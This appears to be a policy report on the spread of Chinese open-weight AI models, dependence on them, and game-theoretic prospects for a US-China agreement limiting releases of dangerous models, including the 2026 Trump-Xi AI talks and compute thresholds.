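People make derived models by training, compressing or merging existing ones. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model that its uploader had tagged "Qwen". Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face's count was 151,448 by August, with 180 to 210 new models a day.

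Many of these are probably idle. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and interest in an open model lasts only about six weeks on average. An uploader can also post a hundred trivial variations of a model. Lambert and Brand exclude copies that were only repackaged for home computers and derived models with five or fewer downloads, yet they still attribute a jump in June 2024 mostly to spam. But the count also leaves out some of the most important users, because a bank or ministry that adapts Qwen for its own work has no reason to upload the result.

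Traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, reflects actual use more closely because it counts the tokens people pay for. Among the leading open models there, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models, open or closed, were open, and seven of those were Chinese, according to Mozilla. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want low prices and easy switching. Its figures exclude users such as a hospital that contracts directly with OpenAI or a ministry that runs K3 in its own building.

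Surveys can reach some of those users. Mozilla and the research company SlashData found that 79 per cent of the developers they asked used open models and 71 per cent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models made it into finished products or services in regular use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers most often blamed infrastructure costs (27 per cent) and worries about security, privacy or compliance (26 per cent), while only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.

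### How Qwen replaced Llama

Dependence on an open model has not lasted long so far. Mistral's models led downloads after ChatGPT's release, then Meta's Llama 3 took over in 2024, and Chinese models moved ahead in the summer of 2025. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025, with 325.4 million against 323.7 million. Six months later, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama 476 million.

New work shifted away from Meta even faster. By Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen's share of new derived models rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44 per cent to 11 per cent. On OpenRouter, Meta had 37.4 per cent of traffic among the leading open models in January 2025 and none a year later. Developers left even though Meta had started with the most popular models, many thousands of projects built on them and a large community of programmers.

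They left partly because switching took little work. They could keep their training data and tests, and both model families run on the same NVIDIA chips and much of the same software. If a better American series appeared, Qwen could presumably lose its position in the same way.

Llama still gained about 152 million downloads in the six months after Qwen passed it, although Meta was publishing little. Some of these were automatic requests, but existing products also keep using the model they started with, and can do so for years even if new projects quickly move to another family.

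### The comparison with telecoms equipment

Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that dependence will come from what surrounds the model. The large Chinese telecoms equipment makers Huawei and ZTE used Chinese state credit to help win customers in poorer countries. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network, without the demands to open up its economy that came with Western loans. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But repayment stretched over more than a decade, and Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some.

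Removing Chinese equipment from telecom networks is expensive even for a rich country. The US Congress first set aside 1.9 billion dollars to replace it in rural American networks, but approved costs reached 4.98 billion, and the work was unfinished six years later. A weight file can be deleted without removing any equipment. Sharma accepts this difference and says the risk lies in chips, cloud contracts, engineers' training and the next release.

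Chinese companies already combine AI models with cloud services and chips. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt alongside an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. DeepSeek designed a data format for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers could run its spring 2026 model on the day it came out. A government that bought Huawei chips to run DeepSeek, signed a long cloud contract and trained its engineers on Huawei's software would find it much harder to leave than a developer who switched from Llama to Qwen.

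So far, few countries seem to be tied in this way. Sharma notes that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days rather than years, and that Southeast Asia's leading regional models have deliberately mixed American and Chinese base models. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. The episode shows how Chinese companies might sell a model and chips as one package, and that Washington could still prevent it.

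Chinese suppliers also have limited hardware to sell. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. African national AI projects rely heavily on American clouds, according to Sharma. A start-up in Nairobi that ran Qwen on NVIDIA chips rented from Amazon would depend on a Chinese company for its next free model and on American companies for its chips and cloud service. In that case, a Chinese release would increase demand for American hardware.

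### Data that would decide between them

Both arguments can be right, because one concerns model weights and the other concerns equipment. Developers moved from Llama to Qwen without changing their chips, so that case shows only that weights are easy to replace. The telecoms case shows that equipment is hard to replace, but Ethiopia bought its equipment with a long loan, and downloading Qwen doesn't require one. A study that followed the same users over several years would provide better evidence.

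| Measurement | If the baseline is easy to replace | If dependence is growing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for a project's next version | Users often change family when a better model appears | Users keep the same family even when another is better |
| Time and money needed to switch | Low, and steady from one version to the next | Higher with each version |
| Chips and clouds that run Chinese models abroad | Mostly NVIDIA chips, from many hosts | Increasingly Huawei chips and Chinese clouds |
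| Response to a price rise or a withheld release | Users leave within months | Users stay and accept worse terms |

DeepSeek's August price rise offers a partial test of the last row. OpenRouter could compare traffic by model and host before and after 16 August. If customers moved to cheaper hosts of the same weights, publication protected them. If they moved to other models, they depended little on DeepSeek. If most stayed with DeepSeek at the higher price, that would be strong evidence of dependence, because OpenRouter's customers can switch more easily than almost anyone. If they left, that would be much weaker evidence that a ministry with its own servers and a five-year contract could do the same.

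An interruption in Chinese releases would be a harder test of whether released models set the baseline. Interconnects predicts funding trouble for Chinese open-weight developers as early as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If releases were interrupted, researchers could see whether governments that use Qwen rebuild on American, European or domestic models, pay for closed ones, or keep the old weights and wait. They would need records of which models governments run and on whose chips, which download counts don't show.

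## What releases do to the prospects of agreement between states

An agreement between states cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. It can only cover what governments still control: unpublished models, the chips that train and run models, and how people use models.

### What an agreement can still cover

An agreement could most easily cover unpublished models, because a government can stop a company from posting files that are still on the company's servers. Chips are harder to hide than files, and few companies can make advanced ones. A limit on chips would slow the training of later models and restrict how many copies of K3 a state could run at once, but it would do little to stop a small group from running K3 on two rented machines.

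A rule about conduct applies whichever model people use. If two states promise never to let AI launch an attack without a human decision, that promise covers both K3 and secret military models. States can also agree to impose duties on the companies that host public models. Most K3 users rent access from a host, so requiring large hosts to watch for cyberattacks would cover most of them. It would miss people who run their own copies, who may include those with the most reason to conceal what they do.

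A promise not to publish is unusually easy to check, because anyone who broke it would put the evidence on a public website. Secret training and secret military use leave no such evidence. Leaks are harder to assess, because an official could post the files anonymously and blame thieves. Experts could probably tell which company had trained the model, but not who had posted it.

### A repeated game about the next dangerous model

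Whether two states would keep such a promise depends on what they expect to happen afterwards. Suppose that in every generation of AI each state has a model that would do serious harm if anyone could download it. Each can withhold its model or release it. The table lists state A's payoff first.

| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

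A state that releases alone gets a payoff of 5 because third countries build on its model. The other state loses those users and still has to deal with the misuse. If both release, neither wins many users from the other, and both face the misuse. In the earlier one-shot game, releasing lowered a state's own payoff by one point, and it released only to change its rival's policy. In this game, releasing raises the state's payoff, and the problem is how to prevent release.

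If the states played once, each would release whatever the other did, and each would get 2. Later generations give them a reason to hold back. Suppose both withhold until somebody releases a dangerous model, and from then on both release everything. Let *d*, the discount factor, be what a point in the next generation is worth today. A state that releases now gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later generation (2 instead of 3). Those losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ and so on, which equals *d*/(1 − *d*). Withholding is at least as good when this sum is 2 or more, which means

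*d* ≥ 2/3

When *d* is 0.9, the later losses total 9 points, far more than the gain. When *d* is 0.5, they total only 1 point, and both states release.

Developers outside the agreement make it harder to keep. Let *e* be the chance in each generation that at least one of them publishes an equally dangerous model, and suppose that this also ends cooperation for good. A state that withholds today then has only a 1 − *e* chance of finding cooperation intact in the next generation, so *d*(1 − *e*) takes the place of *d*:

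*d*(1 − *e*) ≥ 2/3

If each outsider independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing, five outsiders make *e* about 23 per cent. With *d* at 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.696 and the agreement holds. A sixth outsider raises *e* to about 26 per cent and lowers the left-hand side to 0.662. The agreement then fails, even if no outsider has published anything, because each state expects cooperation to end soon enough that it would rather take the 5 points now.

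### Why the limit is five outsiders

The most important assumption is that cooperation cannot restart with the next model. This does not follow from the permanence of released files. An outsider's model stays public, but the two states can still withhold the next generation of models.

Suppose instead that an outsider's release interrupts withholding for only one generation, in which both states get 2. A release by either state still ends cooperation for good. The condition becomes *d*(1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 2, and with *d* at 0.9 the agreement holds with up to 29 outsiders instead of five. The difference is due entirely to how the states respond to an outsider's release, which they could settle in advance. For example, a treaty could provide that a third party's release does not change the signatories' duties on later models.

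The states can also forgive each other after a limited punishment and still deter breaches. With *d* at 0.9 and no outsiders, a state that breaks the agreement gains 2 points but loses 2.44 from three generations of punishment. It would lose only 1.71 from two generations, so a shorter punishment would not deter it.

The number of independent outsiders also depends on domestic law. A Chinese developer is an outsider only if Beijing cannot or will not stop it, and the draft in Announcement No. 48 would let Beijing refuse it a licence. An outsider also needs enough chips to train a dangerous model, and countries other than the United States and China account for only about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to figures from Bogaart and colleagues.

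Permanence does matter in one way, because every published model gives outsiders a better starting point for training the next one. A release in this generation can therefore raise *e* in later generations. With five outsiders, raising each one's chance of publishing from 5 to 6 per cent is enough to break the original agreement.

Finally, *d* has to include the chance that later generations of models will matter. If a state thinks there is an even chance that the next model will settle the contest, its *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 and it has no reason to cooperate. Such a state might well keep its decisive model secret, a danger that an agreement about releases would not address.

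### Whether a release slows a race

Companies train better models partly to sell them, and a strong free model reduces what they can earn. If customers value a closed model at 10 dollars a day and the best free one at 6, the closed model's developer can charge about 4. If somebody then releases a free model worth 8, the developer can charge only about 2, and other companies have less reason to train a model worth 10.

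However, a company that already has the model worth 10 may not slow down. Improving it to 13 would add 3 dollars to the price whether the free model was worth 6 or 8. The incentive weakens only if the company expects free models to overtake its current model. If a free model worth 11 is coming, the improvement will add 2 dollars to the price instead of 3, but the company won't be able to charge anything without it.

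Governments compete for reasons other than revenue. A government that had decided it was too far behind to compete might start spending heavily once a release brought its researchers close to the frontier. It would hardly care that free models reduce companies' income. This is the main argument that releases make races between states worse, even if they ease races between companies.

The argument applies mostly to countries that have chips but lack experience, because weights do not come with the means to train a successor. Most governments that have adopted open models so far, such as Singapore's, have also used them to avoid an expensive race. Both arguments have limited force for the two states that would have to sign an agreement, since they were racing before K3 and have many reasons to continue. Releases probably affect the prospects of agreement more by changing the number of capable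 outsiders than by changing the two states' enthusiasm for racing.

### Fear of monopoly and the value of a pause

A state may be less afraid of a rival's AI if it has something similar. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the extreme case in which other governments believe the United States will soon be the only country with AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. Those governments might attack first to prevent this. Publishing a model should reduce this fear, because no country can have a monopoly on a model that everyone can download.

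A release reduces the fear only up to the level of the published model. Beijing learned nothing from the release of K3 about the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep to themselves. To reassure China in this way, an American company would have to publish its strongest model, which would also help criminals most. A Chinese release can reassure third countries that no American company will control their access to AI, but it does not reduce the American lead.

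The opposite worry is that open models make it pointless for the leading companies to pause. AISI put the best open model four to seven months behind theirs on cyberattacks. If they stopped, an open developer that kept its pace would reach their level in about that time and publish its model. In Hall (2026), *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica similarly argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable ones from malicious people elsewhere.

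A pause could gain more time than the lag suggests if the followers depend on the leaders. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers has nothing better to copy once it catches up. If half of its progress had come from copying, it would then continue at half speed. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress comes from copying, and the two governments dispute how much copying takes place.

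Stoica's objection is also strongest against a pause by one country. If Chinese developers joined the pause, they would not undo it, and its success would again depend on how many outsiders could. An agreement would have more difficulty meeting Stoica's other objection, which is to leaving the most powerful AI with a few companies. If the states banned publication but allowed private training, the leading companies would get further ahead of everyone else, and the fear of monopoly would grow. An agreement that lasted several generations of models would therefore need to limit training or share the benefits in some way.

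### The same model for everyone to test

When a company publishes a model's weights, officials in Washington and Beijing can test the same files without asking the developer for access. They can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing a short digital fingerprint of each. With a closed foreign model, they can test only what the developer chooses to offer, and the developer may change it without telling them.

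Governments have been slow to use this opportunity. By June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model came out, according to *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a CNAS report on the dangers of Chinese AI. Remler wants the department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of each release. The aim is to protect Americans rather than to prepare negotiations, but prompt public results would also give Chinese officials specific findings to check or dispute.

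The objection is that testing a public model may reveal a danger that nobody can remove. If testers find that K3 can exploit a particular browser, the browser's maker can fix the flaw, but there may be no equivalent fix if they find that a model gives good instructions for making a biological weapon. Tests are therefore much more useful before publication, when the developer can still retrain the model or keep it closed.

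The United States and China could agree on a set of tests. Each government would run them on its own companies' models before release, and the other would repeat them once the weights were public. A government that had understated a danger would then have to explain why the results differed. The other government could not repeat the tests on closed models, so the arrangement would put more pressure on China's developers to report honestly than on America's, unless Washington offered some access to closed models in return.

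### Signalling restraint

A state with a large lead has to convince others that it will not use the lead against them. Patell and Guest call this restraint and give two reasons it is hard to prove. The state may become so much stronger that its present conduct is a poor guide to how it will act later, and today's penalties look trivial to it. Its aims may also change, because governments change and power can alter what leaders want.

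They sort the costs that a state can accept as proof by when it pays them and whether its later conduct makes a difference.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public promise | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive state would pay it too |
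| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a foreign base | An aggressive state would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, with some of it back for good conduct | A deposit held by a third party | The deposit may be too small |

The troops and the base are ways to show resolve. They work less well for showing restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack. It would accept the sacrifice, wait until it was strong enough, and then do as it liked.

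Publishing a strong model can look like good evidence of restraint, because the state permanently gives up the chance to be the only one that has it. This resembles what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes it very difficult or impossible for a state to threaten others later. But publishing forecloses only a monopoly on that one model. An aggressive state with a much stronger model in reserve would still be willing to publish the weaker one, so a rival would also have to believe that the state had no stronger model in secret. Checking this might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

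They also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how a model should behave. A hosted model trained this way might refuse to help foreign customers attack a third country. This training would do less to restrain the state that holds the weights, because anyone with the weights can cheaply train such refusals away.

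A deposit is more promising for an agreement about releases. In the repeated game with *d* at 0.5, a state that released gained 2 points immediately and lost 1 point later. If it would also forfeit a deposit worth at least 1 point, withholding would be at least as good as releasing. With *d* at 0.9 and six outsiders, a deposit of about 0.05 points would be enough. These amounts are small because the temptation in the game is small. Patell and Guest doubt that any realistic deposit would outweigh the gain for a state that expected lasting dominance.

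Real rivals are less certain than the hard case assumes. They may doubt that dominance through AI is possible, that the United States is close to achieving it, or that the United States would use it against them. If so, several weak signals together might reassure them enough to prevent an attack. The reassurance also only has to last until the rival expects to catch up. If strong models regularly become public within a year, that period is short, which is one way open releases could make restraint easier to believe.

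### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Before they met again in Washington in late September, *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (The Straits Times, 2026) listed military risks, copying models by distillation and chip exports as the main subjects.

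At their September summit, the US and China agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

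Neither announcement on AI mentions open weights, although Hall's article described open models that week as a problem facing both leaders. The leaders may have discussed the subject privately, but they announced no limit on releases and no plan to negotiate one.

The incident channel could still be useful when someone misuses a public model. Suppose criminals in a third country use K3 to attack an American hospital. Investigators might find traces of a Chinese model and suspect the Chinese state. Moonshot would have no record of the attack. Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility and offer help, although Washington would have to decide whether to believe the denial.

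The talks in November came closer to addressing releases. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a test can change what the public gets only before release. But exchanging methods does not oblige either government to act on the results.

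After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is a rule about conduct, so publishing a model does not weaken it. Its scope is unclear because Bessent referred at one point to any military decision and at another to major operations. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

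The United States tightened its chip controls unilaterally in the week of the meeting. Bessent told reporters that American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. At the same gathering, Trump rejected global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

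### Whether 10²⁶ could become a common limit

The June US order and the October Chinese draft show that both governments are willing to control models as well as chips. The rescinded US diffusion rule and the Chinese draft both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute, so officials negotiating a common limit would at least have a number both sides had already considered reasonable.

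However, an American company could have escaped the diffusion rule by publishing its model, whereas the Chinese draft requires a company to get a licence before publishing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶, but it requires developers to provide safety plans and incident reports and does not restrict publication.

The governments also had different purposes. The June order followed a report that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) presents China's draft as protection for core national assets. It traces the policy partly to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Beijing blocked the sale in April. A rule meant to keep valuable technology in the country may not stop a dangerous model from spreading inside it.

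A limit of 10²⁶ operations would also miss some of the models that worry people, such as K3, which probably took less computing power to train. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a fixed limit will miss more models over time. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

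Some of the other tests in China's draft would suit an agreement better than others. A place in the global top ten is a poor measure of danger, because a model can drop out of the list without becoming any safer. Remler argues more generally that policy should depend on what a model can do rather than on how far it trails the leaders. The draft's tests for agents come closer to this, because they measure ability in absolute terms. According to 荣, one covers systems that can divide a job into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90 per cent of them, and another covers systems that can coordinate 60 or more agents. These tests measure usefulness more than danger, however, so a common limit could instead use results such as completing a simulated attack on a company network.

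Agreement is also harder because Beijing could keep a promise about publication more easily than Washington could. Once its catalogue is in force, China's commerce ministry can refuse a licence, whereas an American developer could go to court to challenge an order not to publish, as Bernstein did over encryption. This matters less at present because the American companies with the most dangerous models choose to keep them closed. It would matter more if the United States followed the advice to publish stronger models.

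Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues for that leadership partly because it could help the United States and China reach an agreement. If both countries had frontier open-weight models, their commitments would be comparable and easier to match. An American proposal to limit open models would also look less like an attempt to damage China's AI industry if it restricted American models as well. Hedlin suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery.

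This might make American proposals more credible, but a published model is a poor bargaining chip because a state cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it, as it could dismantle a missile. The state can still bargain with its policy of releasing models, including any subsidy behind it. Hedlin's payments would be useful for this because Washington could offer to tighten the safety standards or end the programme in return for similar steps by Beijing. It could make that offer without publishing a model near the limit of what is safe.

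A more modest agreement would only require each government to notify the other before one of its companies published a model above an agreed level of ability, and to share the results of agreed tests. China could get this information from its registration system. The United States would have to rely on its voluntary 30-day review or pass a law requiring developers to report. Neither government would need the power to forbid a release, and both would have some time to fix vulnerable software before the weights became public.
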